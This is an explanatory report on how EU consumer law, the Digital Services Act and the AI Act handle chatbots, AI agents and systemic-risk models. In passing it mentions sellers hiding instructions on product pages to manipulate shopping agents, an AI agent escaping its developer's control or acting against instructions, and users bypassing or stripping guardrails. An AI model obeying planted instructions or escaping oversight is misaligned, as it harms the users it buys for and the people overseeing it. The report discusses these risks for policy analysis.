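If the service falls short, the consumer can first require the trader to fix it free of charge. If that fails, the consumer can claim a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. With a subscription, the trader has to prove that the service worked properly during the relevant period. A subscriber can usually cancel without charge if the provider replaces the model behind the service with a noticeably worse one. National law governs compensation.

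For AI, the hard part is deciding what counts as a fault. A consumer has a strong claim if a company advertises a tax chatbot as accurate and it gets basic allowances wrong. But one wrong answer from a general chatbot is probably normal for services of this kind. The warnings that the Italian authority obtained may make a claim over such an answer harder, because they lower what a user can reasonably expect. A banner alone does not exempt a trader from the legal standard, since the consumer must expressly and separately accept any departure from it. However, the trader can still argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes.

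### Unsafe products, and whether an app is one

The General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, has applied since 13 December 2024. It requires businesses to sell only safe consumer products, and covers products and risks for which the EU has no more specific safety rules. Under Article 6, safety assessments must consider a product's evolving, learning and predictive functions where the nature of the product requires this, and its protection against hackers if an attack could make it unsafe.

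An AI coach on an exercise bike might adapt to an older rider and gradually learn to push him too hard. The manufacturer must consider before the sale how the coach's behaviour might change. If the bike seriously injures someone, the manufacturer must report the accident. If the manufacturer recalls the bike, it must normally offer owners a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund.

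The regulation less clearly applies if the company sells the same coach as a phone app. The regulation defines a product as "any item" and does not mention software. A company could argue that an item is a physical thing, and that legislators named software when they wanted to include it, as they did in the Product Liability Directive a year later. An authority could reply that learning is something software does, and that the regulation's recitals mention depression and loss of sleep, which apps are more likely to cause than household appliances are. Recital 166 of the AI Act calls the regulation a "safety net" for AI that is not high-risk, but it refers to AI systems "related to products", so it does not settle whether a standalone app is covered.

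Whether AI counts as a product matters most for companion chatbots. If they are products, an authority could order one off the market because it endangers users' mental health, without proving that it manipulated users or distorted their decisions. For now, authorities have a clearer legal basis for acting against AI built into a device.

### Enforcement across borders

A company can launch a chatbot in all 27 member states on the same day, but consumer authorities are national, and a warning issued in Italian does little for users in Portugal. The Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, (EU) 2017/2394, lets authorities request help from one another, investigate the same trader together and negotiate commitments that cover several countries. The Commission coordinates the largest cases but cannot impose fines.

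The Commission wants to change this and has proposed a revision of that regulation together with the Digital Fairness Act. The revision would let it investigate the largest cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the infringement must harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. An infringement involving a popular chatbot could easily meet this threshold.

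These powers are also why the Commission wants a regulation instead of another directive. The Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. In other coordinated cases, national authorities could still impose fines, and the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

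The Commission presented the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only twelve months after entry into force, so the existing directive will govern AI for some time. The proposal keeps the directive's main tests and adds more specific duties, and a breach of any of these duties would automatically be unfair.

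**Deceptive design.** Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a chatbot company, whereas a similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The Commission could add new dark patterns to a list of banned ones.

**Personalised advertising and prices.** Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the recitals extend these limits to product recommendations in natural language, which would include those made by chatbots. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm consumers whom the trader knows to be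 minors or vulnerable.

Both bans are narrow. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable, and it is unclear whether a company "knows" that a user is desperate when its chatbot infers this from a conversation no employee reads. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerability, but Article 12 does not include that ban.

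**AI agents that buy.** Under Article 26, consumers using a shopping agent for the first time would choose whether to approve every purchase, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for approval, whatever the consumer had chosen.

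In the washing-machine example, an agent with full freedom to buy would therefore have to stop, reveal the commission and wait for an answer. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the law firm Bristows doubts whether a commission due only after a completed sale is a payment "for proposing" the contract. Even so, a provider that earns more from one machine than the other seems to have a conflict of interest.

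The proposal helps less when an agent goes wrong for other reasons. William Fry points out that national law would decide who bears the loss if the agent misunderstands an instruction. Article 10 protects consumers from manipulative interfaces, but does not mention sellers that manipulate the agent, for instance by hiding instructions on a product page. One such page could mislead thousands of agents before any of their users noticed.

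**Human customer service.** In *Tarbijad väärivad internetis osteldes õiglast kohtlemist*, Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, complains that a chatbot is increasingly the only contact people have when something goes wrong. Article 25 would let consumers ask for a human, free of charge, when other channels are not effective. The right would begin only after they have signed a contract, so it would not help someone misled by a sales chatbot before buying.

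### The dispute over the off switch

Article 17 covers products that foreseeably encourage compulsive or excessive use. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds of feature that adults would be able to switch off: autoplay and endless content, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for frequent use, and features that simulate personal relationships. The recitals link simulated relationships to AI companions and general chatbots. The authorities that supervise an AI system under the AI Act would also enforce this duty, so the AI Office could end up supervising how ChatGPT keeps its users engaged.

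Critics object that the features would stay on until the user acts. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt argues that an off switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on users of apps designed to undermine their choice. Her group wants addictive features to start only after a user explicitly agrees. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak calls the opt-out a "historic mistake". Most participants in the Commission's consultation also wanted the features off by default for everyone, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Issues Responses To Digital Fairness Consultation* (2026), though respondents to such consultations are not a representative sample.

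McGrath defends the proposal as giving consumers "more choice and control" and businesses simpler rules. Choice is a reasonable argument for autoplay, which many adults like. It also has some force for companion chatbots, because their users came for a simulated relationship, and switching that off by default would disable the product.

But the switch is least useful to those who need it most. A depressed nineteen-year-old whose chatbot begs her not to leave could turn the pleading off, but the pleading makes her less likely to want to. Legislators could let companies leave companionship on by default but require them to switch off pleas to stay unless the user asks for them.

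The existing directive may already help her. A trader can exert undue influence by knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, which could include grief as well as illness. The Digital Fairness Act would add such circumstances to its general definition of vulnerability. That definition would be wider than the AI Act's closed list of weaknesses.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

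A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, would give children stronger protection. It covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots as well as social media, video platforms and games, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Its best-known measure, the limit on children under 15 opening accounts by themselves, applies to social networks and video platforms. Chatbot providers would instead have to design their services to be safe for minors.

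National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* mentions measures against emotional dependency and inappropriate use of what a chatbot remembers about a child, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

The protection would apply only to people under eighteen. The Brussels Times opinion article *Europe protects children online. Who protects everyone else?* argues that adults are equally vulnerable to emotional manipulation, and that the Digital Fairness Act should cover AI that detects loneliness or distress and exploits it to keep people engaged or spending.

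### Buyers, users and everyone else

Consumer law is strongest against mass harm that comes from a single commercial choice, such as how a company sets a commission or words a warning. An authority can make the company change that choice for millions of people. The total harm can be large even when each person loses little. The European Commission estimates that manipulative practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*.

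Consumer law offers very little against a catastrophe caused by someone else's use of AI. In the earlier example, an attacker gets a general assistant to write code against a city's waterworks. The assistant has not misled him, and he has no grounds for complaint under the contract directive because he got what he wanted. The residents have no contract with the provider and made no transactional decision. Product safety law comes closest, because it depends on danger rather than on a contract. But an authority would first have to establish that the assistant is a product, and then that a test written to protect consumers' health and safety extends to people who never used the assistant.

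Consumer law has one indirect route to addressing systemic AI risks, through its rules on misleading claims. If a provider falsely advertises that its assistant never helps with cyberattacks, an authority could treat the claim as misleading, provided it was likely to influence consumers' choice of assistant. The provider could comply by deleting the claim without changing the assistant.

Some harm to society falls outside consumer law even when the people affected are the chatbot's own users. A chatbot that quietly slants its answers before an election may change how millions of people vote, but a vote is not a transactional decision. An authority could argue that users would have stopped using the chatbot had they known about the slant, but it would then be protecting their choice of chatbot rather than the election.

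## How does the Digital Services Act treat society-wide harm from chatbots?

Unlike consumer law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) protects elections directly. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to look for ways they may harm society and to reduce that harm, even if nobody has complained. On 31 August 2026 the Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in this group. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, must meet these duties from January 2027, but it is unclear whether they cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web.

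### What the largest services must do

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. The Act defines a platform as a service that publishes content its users supply, such as Instagram or X. The Commission designates these large services under Article 33, and each then has four months to comply with the rules.

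Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires them to assess the systemic risks that stem from their design, their functioning or the way people use them. The Act does not define systemic risk, but lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, media freedom and non-discrimination
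- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being

A service must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

Article 35 requires the service to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, the options include changing the service's design, moderation or advertising. The service must also consider how a measure affects fundamental rights, because deleting too much content can harm free expression.

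A case against TikTok shows how closely the Commission may examine a service's design. In November 2026 it made a preliminary finding that TikTok had neglected the danger of "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission suggested TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok can still contest the finding. If it stands, the Commission could object in a similar way to a chatbot trained to prolong conversations.

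Article 36 adds a crisis mechanism. When extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it, the Commission can order the largest services to check whether they are contributing to the threat and to act against it. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, must first recommend this. An order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. During an epidemic, for example, the Commission could order a chatbot's provider to deal with false advice about treatments, though the provider would choose how.

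### Who checks, and who can complain

Because companies assess their own risks, Article 37 of the Act requires each service to pay for an independent audit every year. However, Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that many auditors declined to judge matters that regulators were already investigating. KPMG, for instance, gave no opinion on how TikTok protects minors. The public may therefore learn less from the audits about the problems that most concern regulators.

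Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a regulator request internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results draw readers away from news sites. Other researchers have a right only to data that is public on the service. That right is probably less useful for chatbots than for social media, because a researcher can read public posts on X but cannot see what ChatGPT tells other people.

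Only the Commission can enforce these special duties, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, by early December 2026 the Commission had made preliminary findings of infringement in 20 cases but had fined only three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million).

Under Article 53, users can complain to the regulator in their own country, which passes the complaint on where necessary. People who do not use the service have no such right, even if it has harmed them.

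### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026). That is more than three times the threshold.

In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission briefly reasoned that ChatGPT is a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts in various ways, including by searching the web. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format, so the results can be a paragraph written by an AI model as well as a list of links.

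Ten months earlier, in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the legal scholar Joan Barata doubted that the Act covered ChatGPT at all. The Act regulates intermediaries, which transmit or store other people's information, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. His objection is stronger for ordinary conversation than for web search, where ChatGPT does act as an intermediary between users and other people's websites.

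The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead of a search engine. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload until they know about it. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have implied that a model's answers are someone else's content, which could have given OpenAI the same protection.

Labelling ChatGPT a search engine leaves gaps in protection, because some of the Act's rules apply only to platforms. One bans advertising that targets people by profiling them with sensitive data, such as health data. OpenAI already shows advertisements to free users in 31 European countries, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT’s image generation feature* notes that the ban may not apply to the company. Article 39 will still require OpenAI to publish an archive of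 its advertisements, which will show whom they target. The Act's duty to protect minors also applies only to platforms, which leaves OpenAI to address risks to children through its general risk assessment.

Until January 2027, only the Act's general duties for search engines apply to ChatGPT, so the Commission cannot yet fine OpenAI for failing to assess risks to elections or users' mental health.

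### Do the duties cover conversations without a web search?

The news outlet Politico reported that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. In an example Stan takes from Politico, the new duties should apply when a user asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election and it looks up the candidates. They may not apply if the user then asks whom to vote for and ChatGPT answers without searching.

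Article 34 of the Digital Services Act covers risks from a service and its "related systems". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think there is a case for treating the chat function as a system related to search, which would bring its risks under the article. The Commission has left room for this argument by claiming the power to investigate "any related system" where applicable.

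The argument has limits. As Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging, so it has already treated parts of one app separately. OpenAI could also argue that a related system is one that helps the search engine work, such as software that ranks sources. Conversation is a service in its own right, and most people use ChatGPT more for conversation than for search.

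The comparison with Snapchat is inexact, though, because OpenAI's own model writes one side of every ChatGPT conversation. Assessing how that model behaves need not involve reading anyone's messages, whereas inspecting private messages on Snapchat would intrude on the people on both sides.

Drawing the line at web search also has a practical drawback. OpenAI counts a query as a search if it triggers a web search, according to UA.News' *ChatGPT web search reaches 20% of Google's volume*. If the legal duties followed that count, OpenAI could reduce them by making its model search less often. An answer about polling stations would fall outside the duties if ChatGPT relied on its training data, even though such an answer is more likely to be out of date.

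Even if the chat function is not a related system, Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could examine how the model's training affects the answers it gives when it searches. Changes to the model might then improve ordinary conversations too, but OpenAI would have no duty under Article 34 to assess those conversations.

The answer matters most for mental health. The depressed nineteen-year-old in the earlier example confides in a chatbot every night, and little of what she says calls for a web search. The Digital Services Act explicitly names mental well-being, so it is easier to apply to her than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. But if her chatbot were ChatGPT, the duty might cover only the occasional web search, and if it were a companion app with only five million users, the duty would not apply.

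Some companies already include such risks in their reports. Scott and Jahangir found that Google's 2026 assessment added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

### The Grok case

The Commission has a clearer basis for acting when a chatbot is built into a platform that it has already designated. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any image on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users told it to undress women and children in real photographs, and the resulting images spread on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

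The scandal led legislators to add the ban on nudification systems to the AI Act. Under the DSA, the Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026 to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network. The investigation was still open in early December.

According to Vergnolle's study, none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk, and one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. In its 2026 report, X accepts that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir say the report mostly discusses images made elsewhere.

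In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the blue checkmarks that X sells deceptive. X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court, and in September the US government applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Vergnolle treats Grok as a test of the whole system, arguing that if the Commission cannot act effectively against child sexual abuse material, the most clearly illegal content, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. That seems right, although a slow decision is not necessarily a weak one, since it has to survive a challenge in court. The timing of X's own assessment may be a more worrying weakness. A yearly report could not have stopped a button that users began abusing within days. Only the duty to assess critical functions before launch could have done so,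 and the company itself first decides whether a new function is critical.

The DSA can also help enforce the AI Act's new ban. In December 2026 the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they protect users from nudification tools, which people might find through an app store or a search engine. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* explains that such requests can lead to an investigation but do not mean that a company has broken the law.

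### Many users or a powerful model

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but with a different meaning. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the two. Under the DSA, a service has duties because it reaches many people, whereas the AI Act's term covers only risks specific to the advanced capabilities of the most capable models.

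The DSA deals with harm that spreads among users, as when millions of people see the same false claim, while the AI Act deals with harm that passes from a model into the products other companies build on it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market, which the DSA does not require.

If a search engine's chatbot invents a scandal about a candidate, the DSA treats this as a risk to elections, however simple the model is. The AI Act is harder to apply because more advanced models generally invent less, so the risk is not obviously specific to them. Hacker and colleagues see one possible argument that it is, because advanced models make their mistakes sound more convincing, but they call this argument a "narrow road".

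They conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The argument is persuasive for discrimination and false information, since even an outdated model can do great harm if enough people rely on it. It is less persuasive for catastrophic risk, because the number of users doesn't measure how much damage one user can do. A specialised model with two thousand users would fall far below the DSA's threshold, but one of those users might be able to make a pathogen with its help.

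Hacker and colleagues cite critics of the DSA's open list who fear that, without a definition, political pressure and negotiation with the platforms will determine what counts as systemic.

### Recital 118 and the risk of a gap

When an AI model is part of a service designated under the DSA, both the DSA and the AI Act can apply. To avoid duplicate work, Recital 118 of the AI Act says the service is presumed to have fulfilled the corresponding AI Act duties, because it must already manage its risks under the DSA. The presumption does not hold if "significant systemic risks" not covered by the DSA emerge and are identified in the model.

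Letting a DSA risk assessment also satisfy the AI Act makes sense for elections, because OpenAI should not have to assess twice how ChatGPT's search results might mislead voters. It makes less sense for biological weapons, which the DSA never mentions. OpenAI could argue that an attack with such a weapon is a matter of "public security", so an assessment under the DSA is enough. The more broadly the Commission reads "public security" to close gaps in the DSA, the easier it becomes to argue that the AI Act's more specific duties no longer apply.

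There are good objections to that argument. The recital covers only "corresponding" duties, and the DSA has no counterpart to the AI Act's duty to protect a model from theft, for example. A recital can guide interpretation but cannot by itself remove a binding duty. OpenAI also sells its models to other companies, and an assessment of ChatGPT would provide little information about the risks of their products.

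A gap is more likely to arise in practice. The presumption falls away only once someone identifies a risk, and Hacker and colleagues warn that companies may assess the model and the platform separately. One team would test what the model can produce and another would study what users post, but neither would examine what happens when the two combine. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok, whose image generator became a tool for mass harassment because it was part of a network that could show the results to millions. They propose that each assessment take the other into account.

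The Commission's original proposal for the AI Omnibus relied more on the DSA. According to Hacker and colleagues, one of its recitals left advance investigations of such combined services to the Commission's DSA team alone. That team knows platforms well, but testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires different expertise.

Some risks may also fall outside both laws. If ChatGPT confidently gives millions of people the wrong dose of a medicine without searching the web, the DSA's duties may not apply to the conversation, and the AI Act may not treat the error as specific to advanced models.

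### How far "public security" stretches

The DSA's list of systemic risks includes elections, minors and mental health, so the main doubt there is which chatbot conversations count. The list does not include weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, and the ban on illegal content covers these only a little. UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* mentions the sale of explosives and chemicals among the risks that regulators have found, but this concerns goods on online marketplaces. A chatbot that explains to one user how to make a nerve agent does not spread content in the way a marketplace listing does.

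That leaves "public security". The attacker in the waterworks example might use ChatGPT to search the web for known flaws and write his code. From January 2027, the Commission could argue that OpenAI must assess and reduce this risk, because Article 34 covers how people use a service as well as its design. The duty would protect the city's residents even if they had never used ChatGPT, whereas consumer law hardly protects non-users.

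But this protection depends on details unrelated to the danger, such as whether the model uses search or writes the same code from memory. The special duties would not apply if the attacker used an assistant with only ten million users, or downloaded a model and ran it on his own computer, even though the city could still lose its water.

Even where the duties apply, they are vague about dangers of this kind. The DSA does not require a company to test whether its model can design a pathogen or break into a network. Most of the measures in Article 35, such as moderating posts or changing recommendations, suit social media and shopping sites better than chatbots.

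The DSA is least suited to loss of control. If an AI agent escaped from its developer's computers during a test, before anyone in the EU could use it, the risk would not stem from a designated service. If an agent inside ChatGPT began to act against its instructions after release, the Commission could invoke public security and, in an emergency, the crisis mechanism. It could then order OpenAI to take measures, but the order would help only if OpenAI could still control the agent.

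## Which AI models does the AI Act treat as a systemic risk?

The dangers that fit worst into the Digital Services Act, such as engineered pathogens and loss of control over AI, are central to what the AI Act means by systemic risk. But the AI Act ties that risk to the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The Commission can also designate other general-purpose models. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the systemic risks.

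### The parts of the definition

Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
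- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the technology improves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that it is not fixed. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

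The systemic risks listed in Recital 110 include models that could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws, interfere with critical infrastructure, or copy themselves. The recital also lists an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, which closely fits the earlier example of the waterworks attack. Discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy are included too, so systemic risk covers more than catastrophes.

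According to the recital, the risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and depends on factors such as its autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* illustrates this with Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic. Mythos's strength in cybersecurity seems to come from its general skill with software, because a model that can understand and change complex programs can also find their weaknesses.

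It is less clear whether a catastrophe that begins with one person and one chatbot meets the condition about the value chain. It probably does, because the dangerous capability may spread to every product built on the model. A provider could still argue that nothing has spread.

### Why the "Union market" matters

The Act requires a systemic risk to have an impact on the Union market, which is an odd test for a risk from weapons. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the wording may come from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. If the impact has to be economic, large-scale discrimination might not qualify, because its cost to businesses is indirect. They prefer a broader reading that treats fundamental rights as part of the Union market. Article 3(65) partly supports this reading by listing harm to fundamental rights among the causes of a market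 impact, but Hacker and colleagues concede that the impact itself still has to be shown.

The dispute matters little for a catastrophe in Europe, because a pandemic or a city without water would disrupt the economy and so meet the condition on either reading. The condition could exclude a risk confined to another continent, but few dangerous capabilities are useful in only one part of the world.

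A provider also has duties only if it places its model on the EU market. The European Commission counts offering the model for download, through a programming interface or inside a chatbot or app as placing it on the market. It also counts purely internal use if this is essential for providing a service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer outside the EU can avoid the duties by clearly ruling out distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

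### High-impact capabilities or designation

Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with less can also qualify this way if tests show that it matches the most advanced models, but its provider has no duty to notify the Commission of this.

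The second route is designation by the Commission, which can decide that a general-purpose model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* first lists the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the size of the data set and the amount of training compute. The other criteria include the kinds of input and output, performance on benchmarks, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

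This last criterion might allow the Commission to designate a widely used model that is not especially advanced. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* supports this reading, because it treats significant impact due to a model's reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues doubt that the Annex allows this, since the definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models.

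The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). An alert must give reasons, but the Commission decides whether to act on it. The panel could be especially useful for models trained with little compute, because no other rule requires anyone to tell the Commission about them.

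### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before training starts. The duty to notify can therefore arise months before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total compute.

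The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so an estimate of 8 × 10^24 could be acceptable even if the true total was slightly above 10^25. The provider would have to notify once it learned the true total.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model performs well below the most advanced ones. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

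In the Commission's view, a provider cannot use safeguards to argue that its model falls outside the systemic-risk class. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens reduces a systemic risk, but the model remains in the class. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that, under Article 51, a highly capable model with near-perfect guardrails might not present a systemic risk. The Commission's position seems safer, because users may find ways around guardrails, and a provider released from its duties would no longer have to check whether the guardrails still worked.

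A provider whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52(6), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

### Working out the training compute

For many language models, the guidelines give a rule of thumb:

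Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
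| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, just |

The largest of these resembles Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. The Austrian regulator RTR puts the Meta model's compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. As the table shows, a provider can also exceed the threshold by training a smaller model on more text.

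The rule works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule would overstate their compute. Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. In the guidelines' example, each chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

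### What the rule of thumb leaves out

The rule of thumb is usually applied only to a model's initial training on a large body of text. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Developers increasingly use this method to improve reasoning and coding.

The legal total includes reinforcement learning. Recital 111 counts computation intended to improve the model before deployment, and the guidelines include all compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore exceed the threshold if its provider used more than another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning.

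Providers must also count the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a model generates 100 sample answers and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count.

The most important exclusion is probably distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total, so a distilled model could inherit dangerous skills and stay below the compute threshold. If one company made both, the Commission might treat the small model as a later stage of the large one. Under the guidelines, a provider's further development of a model is part of that model's lifecycle, but it is unclear whether this covers distillation.

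The total covers training, including further training by the provider after release. The computation a model uses to answer its users does not count toward the threshold, even though some models perform better when they use more of it.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 400 billion parameters, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use this much. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute, yet may increase the danger more than months of ordinary training.

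### Pressure to change the threshold

The July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online version of the provision, gives it as 10^25 in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament and the Council can block but not amend.

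Criticism of the threshold began before the duties applied. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, February 2025) reported that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold. That July, journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is among the experts who support a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025).

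In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold for systemic risk but not work on the other criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to exceed it within months.

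The Code of Practice, the voluntary code that helps providers comply, was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the site cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Many of them will be well behind the most advanced models by then.

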